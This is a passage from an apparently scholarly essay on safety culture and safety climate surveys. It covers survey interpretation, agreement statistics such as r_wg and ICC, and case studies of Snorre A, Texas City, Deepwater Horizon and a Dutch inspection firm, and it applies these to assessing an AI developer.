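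Sherratt and colleagues would keep climate surveys, which they regard as a validated predictor of safety performance, as long as nobody calls the results culture. In his 2016 review, Cooper keeps the term "safety culture" and calls climate "critically wounded" as a predictor. They agree that a climate survey cannot stand in for culture but disagree about which concept is worth keeping.

### What the critics would lose

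If vague definitions are a reason to abandon a term, researchers would have to abandon "safety climate" as well as "safety culture". Cooper cites a 2014 count of 51 definitions of safety culture and 30 of safety climate. Researchers would also have to abandon "commitment", one of the things climate surveys measure. Astronomers learned a great deal about planets before they agreed on what a planet was. Vagueness does make studies hard to compare, but researchers can reduce that problem by stating which definition they use and what they measured.

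Some critics would drop the term "safety culture", speak only of "organisational culture", and treat safety as one of the things it affects. Cooper calls this foolish because writers on organisational culture have the same trouble with definitions, and because safety would then have to compete with matters such as product quality. His first reason is sound. The second is about keeping managers' attention, which may be a good reason for a company to keep the term but does not make it a better scientific concept.

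Another option is to keep the term "culture" but narrow it. Sherratt and colleagues discuss a proposal to restrict it to assumptions, values and norms, leaving out commitment, knowledge and skills. Training and safety policies would then be conditions that help a culture develop, and reporting a fault would be behaviour that may express it. This answers the objection that culture includes everything. It also makes it possible to say that a company has excellent policies but a poor culture, which is awkward if policies count as culture. The proposal came with a call for a unifying framework and new ways to measure assumptions. Sherratt and colleagues reply that earlier frameworks have not lasted and that researchers can already use long observation to study assumptions. They think researchers lack time, money and access instead.

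Anyone who gives that reply concedes that there is something to find beneath the policies and the survey answers, and that researchers who stay long enough can find some of it. The Challenger accident suggests why it might be worth finding. Researchers who studied each component at NASA separately might have found little wrong, but according to Vaughan, what people had come to regard as normal affected how they understood all the components at once.

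Much of the case for giving up on culture also depends on what the research is for. Sherratt and colleagues want findings that apply across an industry, and a three-year study of one company is a poor way to get them. They acknowledge that such a study is more useful to the company itself. It would also suit anyone judging a particular AI developer, who has little need for findings that apply elsewhere. Cost and access remain obstacles, and access may be the harder one, since the developer decides who sits in on its meetings.

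## What survey answers measure: perceptions, attitudes and agreement

An outsider who cannot attend an AI developer's meetings may still see its staff survey results. Climate researchers treat the answers as descriptions of the workplace by people who see it every day. Guldenmund thinks employees judge the workplace as they describe it, so a climate survey measures attitudes. If employees report what managers do, the score should change only when managers act differently. But if they give an overall verdict on management, a pay rise or an unpopular reorganisation could change the score even though the company treats safety as before.

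### Describing, judging and liking

Suppose the developer's employees say how far they agree with three statements:

- "In the past year my manager has postponed a release because testing was unfinished."
- "Management takes safety concerns seriously enough."
- "I am proud to work for this company."

The statement about a postponed release is a description that someone could check against the release records. If two team members disagree about it, one of them is wrong. Whether management takes concerns "seriously enough" is an evaluation, so two engineers who remember the same postponement might disagree because one thinks a week's delay was generous and the other wanted a month. Pride is a feeling about the employer, and an engineer could be proud of the company's products without knowing how it tests them.

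Griffin and Curcuruto regard climate perceptions as "intrinsically descriptive and cognitive" because they refer to features of the workplace that employees can observe. They regard attitudes such as fatalism about accidents as evaluative and emotional. Climate researchers have made this distinction since the 1970s, when Jones and James stressed that climate is descriptive to separate it from job satisfaction. According to Guldenmund, psychologists at that time thought of attitudes mainly as feelings, so descriptions did not seem to be attitudes.

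Attitude researchers later widened the concept of an attitude. Guldenmund adopts Eagly and Chaiken's definition of an attitude as a tendency to evaluate something "with some degree of favor or disfavor", which can draw on beliefs as well as feelings. In 2000 he wrote that perceptions were not attitudes but one of the processes involved in forming them. By 2007 he argued that perceptions are "infused with the attitudes that underlie them", and that safety climate research is basically attitude research.

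The wording of real climate questions supports him. Zohar and Luria asked workers whether top management "provides all necessary safety equipment" and gives them "a lot of information on safety issues". To answer, a worker has to decide how much equipment is necessary and how much information is a lot. The AI developer's statement, "Management would delay a product over a safety concern", leaves even more room for opinion, because employees have to predict what managers would do.

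Climate researchers also allow for evaluation in their own theory, which makes it hard to keep description and evaluation strictly apart. Neal and Griffin (2002), in *Safety Climate and Safety Behaviour*, draw on an argument that people assess features of their workplace by their own values and by what those features mean for their well-being. Griffin and Curcuruto write that climate rests on individuals' "evaluation of their experiences of safety".

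The difference is probably one of degree. Employees need little judgement to answer the question about a postponed release and a great deal to decide what is "serious enough". Survey writers can choose questions that rely more on description and less on judgement, which seems worthwhile because Clarke found that more clearly perceptual measures tended to predict accidents better.

### Telling climate apart from job satisfaction

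Even if every answer contains some judgement, that judgement might be about safety in particular. To show this, researchers need evidence of discriminant validity, meaning that a measure can be distinguished from measures of other things. The AI developer could add questions about the canteen and job satisfaction to its safety survey. If the safety answers correlated as strongly with opinions of the canteen as with one another, the survey would mostly have recorded how people feel about the company.

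Some researchers' definitions and questionnaires blur this comparison. When Lee surveyed 5,295 employees at a British nuclear site in 1996, he counted satisfaction with the job and with rewards among the dimensions of safety culture. Geert Hofstede narrowed organisational climate to job satisfaction. Neal and Griffin complain that many safety climate questionnaires also include the respondents' own involvement in safety activities. Scores on such a questionnaire will correlate with safe behaviour partly because they include respondents' reports of that behaviour.

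In two studies published in 2000, they and a colleague could distinguish employees' perceptions of safety climate from their safety knowledge, their motivation, and their reports of following rules and helping with safety. But someone who is happy at work might rate the company's safety highly without knowing much about safety or being motivated to work safely. A separate test is therefore needed to see whether these perceptions can be distinguished from job satisfaction and mood.

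One of these studies comes closer to such a test. It also measured general climate, meaning how employees perceived the workplace as a whole, and found that this correlated with safety climate. Neal and Griffin think general climate provides the context in which people evaluate safety. Guldenmund could equally take the correlation as a sign that people's opinion of their employer affects what they report about safety.

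Neal and Griffin also followed employees over time and found that supportive leadership predicted later safety climate, whereas conscientiousness, a personality trait, predicted later motivation and safety behaviour. This suggests that climate answers reflect something in the workplace, not just the respondents' character. Mood could still explain the link with leadership, however, because a supportive manager probably also makes people happier.

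The developer could learn more by comparing staff surveys taken shortly before and after an event that upset employees but had nothing to do with safety, such as a cancelled bonus. If agreement with "I am proud to work for this company" fell sharply and agreement with the safety statements hardly changed, employees would seem to be answering about safety. If both fell equally, Guldenmund's interpretation would seem more plausible.

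### The factor that keeps turning up

Researchers have also tried to learn what the answers measure by looking for factors, which are groups of answers that vary together. The studies Guldenmund reviewed found between two and sixteen factors, or up to nineteen if Lee's list is read literally. Most attempts to reproduce an earlier set of factors failed, although Glendon and Litherland had more success in 2001.

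In a 1995 study, Coyle, Sleeman and Adams surveyed two organisations that both provided health care and social services to elderly people. One questionnaire had 30 questions and the other 32, but the answers formed seven factors in one organisation and three in the other.

Researchers cause some of this confusion because they choose the questions and name the factors. Two researchers can easily give different names to much the same factor. Respondents may also interpret the same question differently. Guldenmund suggests that shop-floor workers might take "management" to mean everybody in the office building, while office staff make finer distinctions.

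In 2000 Rhona Flin and colleagues published a review that grouped the factors from 18 papers into broader themes. As Guldenmund reports, a theme about management appeared in 72 per cent of the papers, themes about the safety system and about risk in 67 per cent each, and themes about work pressure and competence in 33 per cent each. These figures partly reflect what researchers chose to ask, since a management factor is unlikely to appear unless the questionnaire asks about management. Guldenmund warns that if researchers built new questionnaires from these themes, safety climate would come to mean whatever the questionnaires measure.

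Factors about management or company policy also tend to explain the most variation in survey answers. In Cabrera and Isla's survey of airport staff, a factor about the company's safety policies accounted for 38.9 per cent of the variation, and the next factor accounted for 6.4 per cent.

Guldenmund interprets this main factor as the workforce's overall judgment of management, based largely on feeling. People can form an attitude from what they know, from their dealings with someone or from how they feel. Most workers know little about what senior managers do and seldom meet them, so he argues that they have to rely on feeling.

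He supports this with an American survey that Schuman and Presser described in 1981. The interviewers asked people about a bill before Congress that hardly anyone had heard of. Many gave an opinion anyway, and their answers correlated with what they thought of the government's economic performance. They had apparently judged the bill by how much they trusted the government. Similarly, a new employee at the AI developer who likes the chief executive might agree that management would delay a product.

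Guldenmund later qualified his argument. He expects employees' knowledge and experience to matter more where managers regularly meet staff and share information with them. Employees' judgments can also be more specific when the questions concern matters such as training or accident investigations. So answers to the same questions might mostly reflect trust at a developer with 5,000 employees, but experience at one with 50.

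Statistical analysis of a whole workforce can also miss patterns within particular groups. Suppose three engineers answer 1, 2 and 3 to a question about time for testing, and 3, 4 and 5 to a question about support from their supervisor. Three testers answer 3, 4 and 5 about time, and 1, 2 and 3 about support. Within each group, whoever gives a higher answer to one question also gives a higher answer to the other, so the correlation is 1. Across all six people it is -0.2, and a factor analysis would find almost no connection between the questions.

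Guldenmund warns that combining groups with opposed views can hide correlations between survey answers. Questions about top management are less affected because they mean roughly the same thing to everyone. This helps explain why these questions dominate the results, even if local conditions matter more to workers.

Griffin and Neal found in 2000 that survey questions about management values, communication, safety practices, training and equipment formed five factors. These factors also varied together, as parts of one broader factor that reflects how far employees believe the organisation values safety. Neal and Griffin argue that this structure could resolve many of the discrepancies in how many factors studies find, because a questionnaire about specific policies and procedures should produce many factors, while one about the general value of safety should produce few.

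The reply explains a good deal, since different researchers have written very different questionnaires. It works less well for the two organisations that cared for elderly people, if their questionnaires were as alike as the number of questions suggests. It also leaves open what the broad factor is. Zohar and Luria note that researchers generally identify it as management commitment, which they regard as the core meaning of safety climate, whereas Guldenmund sees mostly feelings about management. Part of the factor may reflect how managers behave, because those who organise good training probably also replace faulty equipment promptly. Factor analysis cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it shows only which answers vary together.

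### When individual answers become a group property

Climate researchers can also point out that people who work together often give similar answers, which differ from those of other groups. Personal temperament would not easily explain this, unless similar people happened to end up in the same team. Before researchers treat individual perceptions as a group's climate, they therefore check how closely the members agree. A common measure of agreement is r_wg:

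r_wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance expected from random answering)

Variance measures how far the answers spread around their mean. Researchers calculate it by squaring each answer's distance from the mean, adding up the squares, and dividing by the number of answers minus one. If people picked at random from five equally likely options, the expected variance would be 2. r_wg is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 0 when the answers vary as much as expected from random picking.

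Suppose two teams at the AI developer rate the statement "My manager puts safety ahead of the release date" from 1 to 5.

| | Answers | Mean | Variance | r_wg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 2, 2, 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Team B | 4, 4, 4, 3, 5 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Both teams together | all ten | 3 | 1.56 | 0.22 |

In team A, three answers equal the mean and the other two are each 1 away from it. The squared distances add up to 2, and dividing by 4 gives a variance of 0.5, so r_wg is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. Team B agrees just as closely but has a much higher opinion of its manager, so the two teams have the same climate strength but different climate levels.

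The company average of 3 describes neither team. Only two of the ten employees gave that answer, and a reader who saw only the average might think everyone was lukewarm. The low r_wg for the pooled answers is a reason not to use the average.

Researchers also calculate two intraclass correlations, which compare the differences between teams with the differences within them. ICC(1) is the share of the variation in individual answers that is due to team membership. ICC(2) is the reliability of the team averages, meaning how far the differences between them are real rather than due to chance variation among individuals.

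Both need a figure for the variation inside the teams and one for the variation between them. Inside the teams, the squared distances add up to 4. Dividing by 8, the number of people minus the number of teams, gives 0.5. Each of the ten people belongs to a team whose average is 1 away from the company average, so the squared distances between teams add up to 10. Dividing by the number of teams minus one leaves 10. The two correlations are then:

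ICC(1) = (10 − 0.5) ÷ (10 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.79

ICC(2) = (10 − 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.95

The 4 in the formula for ICC(1) is the team size minus one. About 79 per cent of the variation is due to team membership, and the team averages are highly reliable. A real study would need far more than two teams to estimate these figures well.

Agreement can be high even when ICC(1) is low. If team A had given the same answers as team B, r_wg would still be 0.75 in each team, but team membership would explain none of the variation. The employees would share one favourable view of their managers, and the company average would describe them well. Guldenmund recommended intraclass correlations for checking agreement in 2007, but corrected this in 2010, writing that they estimate reliability and that measures such as r_wg are more suitable.

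### How much do real groups agree?

In Zohar and Luria's study of 36 plants, median agreement (r_wg) was 0.84 within plants for answers about top management and 0.80 within work groups for answers about supervisors. The lowest values were 0.56 for plants and 0.60 for groups. Researchers often require at least 0.70, a conventional but arbitrary cut-off, before they average the answers. The typical plant and group were well above it.

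It is also easier to pass with a long questionnaire. The two medians are for scales of 16 questions, and researchers usually calculate agreement on such a scale as follows:

r_wg for the scale = J × r ÷ (J × r + 1 − r)

Here J is the number of questions and r is the average of the r_wg values for the individual questions. The adjustment is reasonable because averaging over many questions cancels out some of the chance variation in each person's answers. But it also means a group can pass the test even though its members agree only weakly on each question. With 16 questions, an r of 0.13 is enough to reach 0.70, and an r of 0.25 gives 0.84.

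The spread of people's overall scores shows more directly how much they agreed. Within the work groups, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) averaged 0.88 on the five-point scale. It is 0.71 for teams A and B, so the real groups typically agreed somewhat less than these invented ones.

Zohar and Luria also criticise r_wg because it is calculated on the assumption that random answers would cover the whole scale, whereas people tend to use only part of it. If employees avoided 1 and 2 and chose at random among 3, 4 and 5, the expected variance would be 0.67 and r_wg would be about 0.67. That is almost enough to pass, even though the employees agreed only on which end of the scale to use. If random answers are instead assumed to range from 3 to 5, team B's r_wg falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Zohar and Luria therefore measured climate strength by the standard deviation, which requires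 no assumption about random answers.

Their intraclass correlations are harder to interpret. They reported an ICC(1) of 0.22 and an ICC(2) of 0.77 for the plants, and 0.17 and 0.80 for the work groups. ICC(2) normally depends on ICC(1) and group size, because an average of a hundred answers is steadier than an average of ten. With about 110 respondents per plant, an ICC(2) of 0.77 should correspond to an ICC(1) of only about 0.03. With about ten respondents per work group, an ICC(2) of 0.80 should correspond to an ICC(1) of about 0.29.

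Zohar and Luria may have used a different calculation. If the recalculated figures are nearer the truth, employees' views of top management were only weakly related to which plant they worked in, while their views of their supervisor were much more strongly related to their work group. That would fit Zohar's emphasis on supervisors but weaken the case that each plant had a distinct climate. It also shows how a large company's average can be very reliable yet a poor guide to any particular employee's views.

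### Shared moods and mixed signals

Agreement within a group does not show why its members agree. Everyone in team A may have watched the manager skip tests, or they may all be angry because the company just cancelled their project. The conversations that produce a shared view in Zohar's theory can also spread resentment and rumours.

Release records would help to show whether team A's low scores reflect its manager's conduct or the team's mood. If the records showed that the manager had repeatedly held back releases until testing was complete, the scores would probably reflect mood. Without such records, the developer could at least compare the team's scores on safety with its scores on pay or the canteen, to see whether those are low too.

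Low agreement can itself be a finding. Suppose team C answers 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5. Its mean is 3, its variance is 4, and r_wg is -1, because the answers are further apart than random ones would usually be. The manager may listen to the two senior engineers and ignore the two junior ones. A researcher who discarded every team below 0.70 would discard this one, even though its disagreement should be investigated.

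Zohar and Luria use agreement both as a condition for averaging a group's answers and as a measure of how strong its climate is. These uses can conflict, because requiring high agreement removes the groups with the weakest climates from the data. In the 36 plants, groups with a higher climate level also tended to agree more, with a correlation of 0.32, so dropping groups whose members disagreed would probably have raised the average slightly above that of the whole workforce.

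Survey respondents sometimes disagree because they are answering about different things. Guldenmund expects people who are asked to describe a whole organisation will often think of their own surroundings instead, because that takes less effort. One employee might read "management" as the chief executive and another as their team leader. Zohar and Luria reduce this risk by asking separate questions about top management and supervisors.

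The researcher may also have picked the wrong groups. Jones and James's sailors agreed more with others who did the same kind of work than with the rest of their ship. At the AI developer, testers in different product teams might agree with one another more than with the engineers they work beside. Averages for each product team would then hide a clear division between the two professions. To find it, the researcher would have to know each respondent's job as well as their team, but then the answers of a team's only tester would no longer be anonymous.

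## Whether a climate survey reveals the deeper culture

A survey may leave out what a team takes for granted, even if the team's members agree and their scores match what their manager has done. Guldenmund expects a survey to reveal little of this, because members cannot report beliefs they do not notice. Zohar's theory gives more reason to hope that a survey can reveal some of it, because employees who have watched managers choose between safety and output have some evidence of what the managers assume.

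To test whether a climate survey reveals the deeper culture, researchers need organisations where one person surveyed the staff and another examined the workplace by other means. Some accidents provide such cases, when investigators closely examine a workplace that had recently surveyed its staff.

### Snorre A

On 28 November 2004 the Norwegian company Statoil lost control of a well on Snorre A, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. The crew were preparing to reuse part of an old well, which saves time and money (Equinor Industriminne, a website on the company's history). When they pulled out a length of steel casing, the suction drew gas into the well (Statoil, 2005), and the gas escaped through a worn section and up through the seabed. The gas engulfed the platform but did not ignite (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008). Most of the crew left by helicopter, while about 35 stayed and eventually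 stopped the flow by pumping drilling mud into the well.

Staff on the platform had completed a safety culture survey in 2003. *Assessing safety culture* (Antonsen, 2009) compared its results with two investigations of the blowout to see whether the survey had predicted the problems they found. A questionnaire could have detected only some of those problems, although researchers usually cite the case as a favourable survey that failed to predict a damning investigation.

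Statoil's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005) summarises an analysis that the company carried out with a university research unit. It had five main conclusions:

- Statoil had been too slow to integrate the Snorre organisation after taking over as operator in January 2003.
- Work on Snorre was not systematic or planned for the long term.
- Reorganisation had left responsibilities unclear at a busy time.
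- People had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions, which weakened the safety barriers.
- The organisation did not understand risky operations well enough.

Employees know whether their managers welcome objections, so a favourable score on that topic would directly contradict the analysis. They would probably also know if responsibilities were unclear. But a crew that underestimates a danger cannot report doing so. If a questionnaire had asked whether colleagues understood the risks, many might sincerely have agreed. The finding that staff underestimated risks therefore fits Guldenmund's view best. The survey may also have been accurate at the time, since Snorre was still adjusting to its new operator in 2003 and some of the problems could have developed later.

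The investigators knew how the blowout had ended, and accounts of it differ in emphasis. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak*, Statoil's first internal inquiry blamed poor planning, poor appreciation of the risk and "a failure to observe governing documentation". The later analysis added the reorganisation and the unwelcome objections. Wackers and Coeckelbergh blame a culture of optimising business performance and credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform. They say the crew broke several safety regulations to restore power and regain control of the well. Disregard for written rules thus helps to explain both the blowout and the rescue. If the gas had ignited when the power came back on, investigators might well have listed the crew's improvisation as further evidence of a poor culture.

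Bye, Rosness and Røyrvik (2015), in *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning*, warn that investigators who attribute an accident to a poor "health, safety and environment culture" may stop looking for causes too early. Norway's petroleum regulations had included this concept since 2001, so the explanation was already available to anyone investigating Snorre A.

Hindsight does not account for all the findings, because Statoil was already slow to integrate Snorre before the blowout. To find out how much hindsight affected the findings, someone would have to examine a platform that had no accident just as closely. Statoil said it had reviewed other parts of its organisation and found no similar weaknesses. That would support the analysis if the reviews were equally thorough, but the company had an interest in presenting Snorre as an exception.

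### Surveys that recorded the trouble

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. The plant manager, Don Parus, had commissioned an employee survey after a fatal accident in September 2004 because he wanted the "brutal facts" about attitudes there. The consultancy Telos completed it two months before the explosion. Workers ranked "making money" as management's highest priority and "people" as its lowest, according to *BP refinery audit uncovers widespread cracks in safety culture*, an article in the trade magazine ISHN.

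Later inquiries broadly agreed with the workers. In June 2005 an audit team, made up mostly of senior managers from elsewhere in BP, identified about 50 issues that the refinery's managers needed to address. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, says it interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It concluded that BP had a "broken safety culture" (Dittrick, 2007, *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*). These findings are not fully independent of the survey, because BP had released it and the investigators could read it. But the workers answered before the explosion, so hindsight about it cannot have influenced them, although the death in September may have.

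Asking workers to rank aims probably helped, because they couldn't put every aim first and had to say which took priority when two conflicted. If the consultants had asked only whether workers agreed that management cared about people, many might have said yes out of politeness. On Zohar's theory, employees learn which aim takes priority by watching their managers.

The ranking shows what workers thought managers put first, but not why. Managers may have knowingly accepted danger to save money, or they may have assumed that the refinery was safe enough for cost-cutting to do no harm, much as NASA staff thought the pressure to launch did not compete with safety. A company would need different remedies for these two problems.

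The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers. About a month earlier, a team from Lloyd's Register, an inspection and certification company, had spent several days on board. It ran a survey and several focus groups, according to Government Executive's *Fear Kills* (2010). At least 40 workers took part in the confidential survey, the World Socialist Web Site (2010) reported, citing the New York Times. Lloyd's Register told Energy Voice that the rig's owner, Transocean, had commissioned the work to "proactively understand their safety culture".

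The team judged the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management. Almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns and expected action on them "if this was within the immediate control of the rig", but workers thought they risked reprisals if they raised anything that company managers on shore would have to deal with. Fewer than half of those surveyed felt they could report without reprisal their own actions that had created a risk, such as damaging equipment.

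Lloyd's Register remarked that this figure seemed to contradict its reviewers' own appraisal of trust. The figure came from the questionnaire, while the appraisal presumably relied more on what the crew told the reviewers in person. If so, the questionnaire was better than conversation at finding the fear, perhaps because people who fear for their jobs are more candid on a confidential form than in front of crewmates and a visitor paid by their employer. One worker wrote on the form that they were terrified of dropping something from a height because they might be fired for it.

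Some workers thought equipment was unreliable because drilling took priority over planned maintenance, and a separate equipment assessment supported them. It showed that parts of the blowout preventer, which is meant to seal a well in an emergency, had not been fully inspected since 2000. Guidelines required a full inspection every three to five years, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (2010), a summary of the New York Times article.

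The British safety regulator had also inspected four Transocean rigs in the North Sea in 2009. SHP's *Blame culture prominent on Transocean rigs* reports that inspectors praised the company's training and its communication about incidents but warned of an organisational culture of "discipline, blame and zero tolerance".

The inspectors saw other crews in another sea before the explosion, yet they described much the same fear as the Deepwater Horizon's crew. Neither hindsight nor a bad mood on a single rig can easily explain this match, so it is good evidence that a questionnaire can pick up something lasting about a company. But a manager who read only the overall verdict would have been reassured, and the match does not show that fear of reprisals contributed to the blowout.

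### What interviews add

Norway's national rail administration assessed its safety culture in 2010 with a questionnaire and interviews. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, compares the two sets of results and argues from their differences that questionnaires alone are insufficient. A follow-up study in 2011 showed that the administration had put significant effort into improvements, but Rolfsen thinks these efforts suffered from much the same organisational shortcomings they were meant to fix. He advised the administration to get better at managing change, and at understanding the values and assumptions behind everyday practice, before taking more specific action.

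Schein's followers would expect this result, since people who try to change a culture bring its assumptions to the task. But Cooper could attribute it to poor management systems, without mentioning assumptions. To choose between these explanations, researchers need to know what the assumptions were.

Guldenmund investigated this at a Dutch inspection company in 2007. Its 484 employees checked pipes, welds and other metal structures for flaws, sometimes with radioactive sources, at sites ranging from greenhouses to petrochemical plants. They often worked unsupervised, alone or in pairs. A government agency had penalised the company for violations, and the chief executive wanted to know whether management's safety messages were reaching the people in the field.

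Guldenmund posted a questionnaire to every employee, and 187 (39 per cent) returned it. He adapted Zohar and Luria's questions about managers and supervisors and added 18 about colleagues and daily work. The average scores were mildly favourable. On a scale from 1 to 5, supervisors scored 3.13 for supporting safety and 3.52 for enforcing it, and the workforce scored 3.52 for working in a safety-conscious way. Rule-breaking, for which lower is better, scored 2.76. Among field workers, answers about managers and supervisors accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in reported rule-breaking and 64 per cent in reported safety-consciousness. This fits Zohar's theory, although the same people supplied both sets of answers.

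He also used Hearts and Minds, a tool developed for the oil company Shell. For each of 18 safety issues, participants choose which of five levels, from "pathological" up to "generative", best fits their company. Eight managers rated the company 3.30 on average, close to "calculative", the middle level. Two groups of staff averaged 2.23 and 2.34, close to "reactive", where a company acts on safety mainly after something goes wrong.

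In the focus groups, Guldenmund told staff to imagine that the company had just won an award and asked what it was for. They suggested round-the-clock availability, satisfied customers and large contracts, and a few cynics suggested luck, but nobody mentioned safety.

The 11 interviews gave a fuller explanation. The company followed strict safety standards for large petrochemical clients because they demanded it, and lower standards for less demanding clients. If a younger worker refused a job, the company was willing to send an older worker. Workers solved safety problems on the spot, but the solutions rarely reached anyone else. When Guldenmund visited work sites, he saw people working silently and purposefully in draughty sheds and remote corners of industrial plants.

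From this he inferred seven basic assumptions. The most important was "The customer is always right". Another was that the company provides nothing but the best, which showed in its excellent equipment and training. The other five were that employees are independent and like it that way, are blue-collar workers and should be modest about rank, are individualists who work on their own, and accept things as they are, and that people should do their own work and leave other people's alone.

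The first assumption helps explain why managers and workers rated the company differently. According to Guldenmund, many managers were thinking of large clients with strict rules, while workers were thinking of smaller ones. Both groups may have described their own part of the business accurately. Something similar could happen at an AI developer if executives answer a question about testing with the flagship model in mind, while engineers think of the minor updates they release every week.

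Guldenmund found the questionnaire less useful than the interviews for inferring assumptions, although it gave some support to three of the seven. Employees hardly mentioned its topics when they talked freely. Its designers had decided in advance what mattered for safety, and they had not included the company's preoccupation with its customers.

A survey may be able to reveal basic assumptions if the researcher knows what to ask. Employees knew the company's assumptions well. It had repeated the slogan "The customer is always right" to them for many years, and they often mentioned their independence. A statement such as "We turn down a job if the client's site is unsafe" might have revealed the first assumption in a ten-minute questionnaire. But Guldenmund did not know these beliefs beforehand and needed the interviews to find out which statement to include.

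He also acknowledges weaknesses in his inferences. He left the assumptions out of the article he first published because he was uneasy about making such definite claims. When he returned to them, he worked alone at his desk, using a list of themes from Schein, and did not test the results at the company. Employees had tended to agree with his observations during the study, but he was there as the outside expert. He wonders whether the mistrust he saw between levels of the company came mainly from a series of recent takeovers. He also warns of circular reasoning, because a researcher infers assumptions from what people say and do and then checks them against the same kind of evidence. Another researcher might have inferred a different set of seven assumptions.

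The company's safety record does not settle which method was more accurate. The company said that nobody had died or been severely injured in its 70 years, which does not fit well with calling it "reactive". But it investigated incidents only when a client or the government demanded it, so lesser accidents could have gone unnoticed. Ratings on such maturity ladders may also be misleading. A later study, *'Ladder'-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022), reports that higher ratings went with worse outcomes.

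### What a handful of cases can prove

Snorre A, Texas City and Deepwater Horizon are well known because something went badly wrong there, which makes it hard to generalise from them. Suppose that 200 refineries survey their staff and four later explode, three of which had bad survey results. If 50 refineries had bad results, 6 per cent of those exploded and fewer than 1 per cent of the others did, so bad results were a sign of higher risk. If 150 had bad results, 2 per cent of each group exploded, so bad results were no sign of higher risk. Someone who studies only the four explosions cannot tell which case is true.

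Kvalheim, Antonsen and Haugen partly avoided this problem by comparing offshore installations that had serious incidents with the industry average. Only one of these installations had scored below average a year earlier, and the changes over time were so small that managers might not have acted on them. The researchers call their results inconclusive. Even a clear result would have shown only whether surveys can predict accidents, and a survey could describe a culture accurately without predicting them.

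When a survey misses something, hidden assumptions are only one possible reason. The questions may have been poor, or employees may have been afraid to answer honestly. If people on Snorre A did not feel free to object at work, some may not have felt free to object on a questionnaire either. In a master's thesis, James (2023) found the highest climate scores at the worksite with the worst safety performance, which had recently had an accident serious enough to keep someone off work. Workers there may have taken the dangers for granted. They may also have been anxious to please, or impressed by the attention safety received after the accident.

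Regulators can follow up a survey before an accident happens. *RNNP*, a survey by Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, showed employees' assessments of safety culture getting worse in 2017, although the indicators of major accident risk were improving. Havtil sent researchers to interview workers, and the interviews suggested what was wrong. More workers now worried that recent changes had unintentionally made their work riskier.

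A better test would use two teams, one to survey a company and the other to interview and observe its staff, with neither seeing the other's results until both had finished. The survey team would then add questions about whatever it had missed and repeat the survey with a promise of anonymity. If the second survey found what the first had missed, the first questionnaire was poor or employees had been afraid to answer candidly. If their answers still showed no sign of an assumption that clearly guided their behavior, Guldenmund's case for a hidden layer would be much stronger.

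## How long a climate measurement holds, and what it predicts

Even an accurate survey describes a company on one date. Many researchers regard climate as temporary and culture as lasting, and Griffin and Curcuruto describe climate measures as a "snapshot" that indicates the underlying culture. If this view is right, a survey could go out of date within months while the culture stays the same. A reader of a year-old survey of an AI developer needs to know whether it still describes the company, and whether it was ever a good predictor of what might go wrong.

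### Is culture more stable than climate?

Suppose the AI developer replaces a manager who rushed releases with one who often delays them for testing. On Zohar's theory, the team's climate score should rise once members have seen the new pattern, and stay high for as long as the manager keeps to it. On Guldenmund's view, the score might also rise, but the improvement would be fragile if people at the company still took for granted that they could fix any fault after release. Other teams might work around the new manager, and the old habits might return when she left. Denison thinks climate and culture are much the same thing, so his argument gives no reason to expect one to outlast the other.

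Repeated surveys alone would rarely show who is right. A score that stays high for three years could mean that the manager has been consistent or that the team's assumptions have changed. The first may even lead to the second. Guldenmund reports that Schein saw climate as culture in the making, which fits Schein's idea that a solution becomes an assumption once it has worked for long enough.

The evidence that culture is stable is thin. In a review of safety culture research that he published in 2000, Guldenmund lists relative stability as a characteristic of organisational culture, but his only support is one sentence citing a 1986 finding by De Cock and colleagues that organisational culture was stable for at least five years. He does not describe their sample or method, and the finding is about organisational culture in general, not safety culture. He also says most of the characteristics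 he lists apply equally to climate, so the finding is poor support for the claim that culture lasts longer than climate.

Geert Hofstede's work gives some reason to doubt the contrast. According to Guldenmund, Hofstede held that people learn their deepest values in childhood and keep them, while organisations differ mainly in their practices, which are easier to change. Guldenmund replies that some beliefs within organisations go deeper than practices. That is plausible, but it does not show how long such beliefs last. Researchers also have to avoid defining whatever changes as "climate" and whatever persists as "culture", because then no survey could prove them wrong.

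### How quickly a score goes out of date

More direct evidence comes from a multinational chemical manufacturer that surveyed its staff in 2007. Bergman, Payne and colleagues (2014), in *The Shelf Life of a Safety Climate Assessment*, compared the results with the company's incident records for about two years before and two years after the survey. The data covered 7,467 employees at 42 sites in 12 countries, and more than 14,000 incidents. The questionnaire had eight questions adapted from Zohar and Luria's, and each site's score was the average of its employees' answers.

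Bergman and colleagues counted incidents per employee over the first month after the survey, the first two months, and so on up to 24 months. For each period they calculated how much of the difference between sites the climate score explained. They allowed for other influences, such as how hazardous a site's chemical process was and how many of its respondents worked in operations rather than in an office. The minor incidents were mostly small injuries that needed first aid, or damage costing less than $10,000. The more serious ones included broken bones, cuts that needed stitches, and damage of up to $150,000.

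| Months after the survey | Minor incidents: share explained by climate | More serious incidents: share explained by climate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 10.8% |
| 1–2 | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| 1–3 | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| 1–4 | 3.4% | 1.9% |
| 1–6 | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 1–12 | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 1–24 | 5.4% | 0.9% |

The climate score barely predicted near misses or "learning events", which were events, such as a leaking pipe, that employees could report if they thought others might learn from them.

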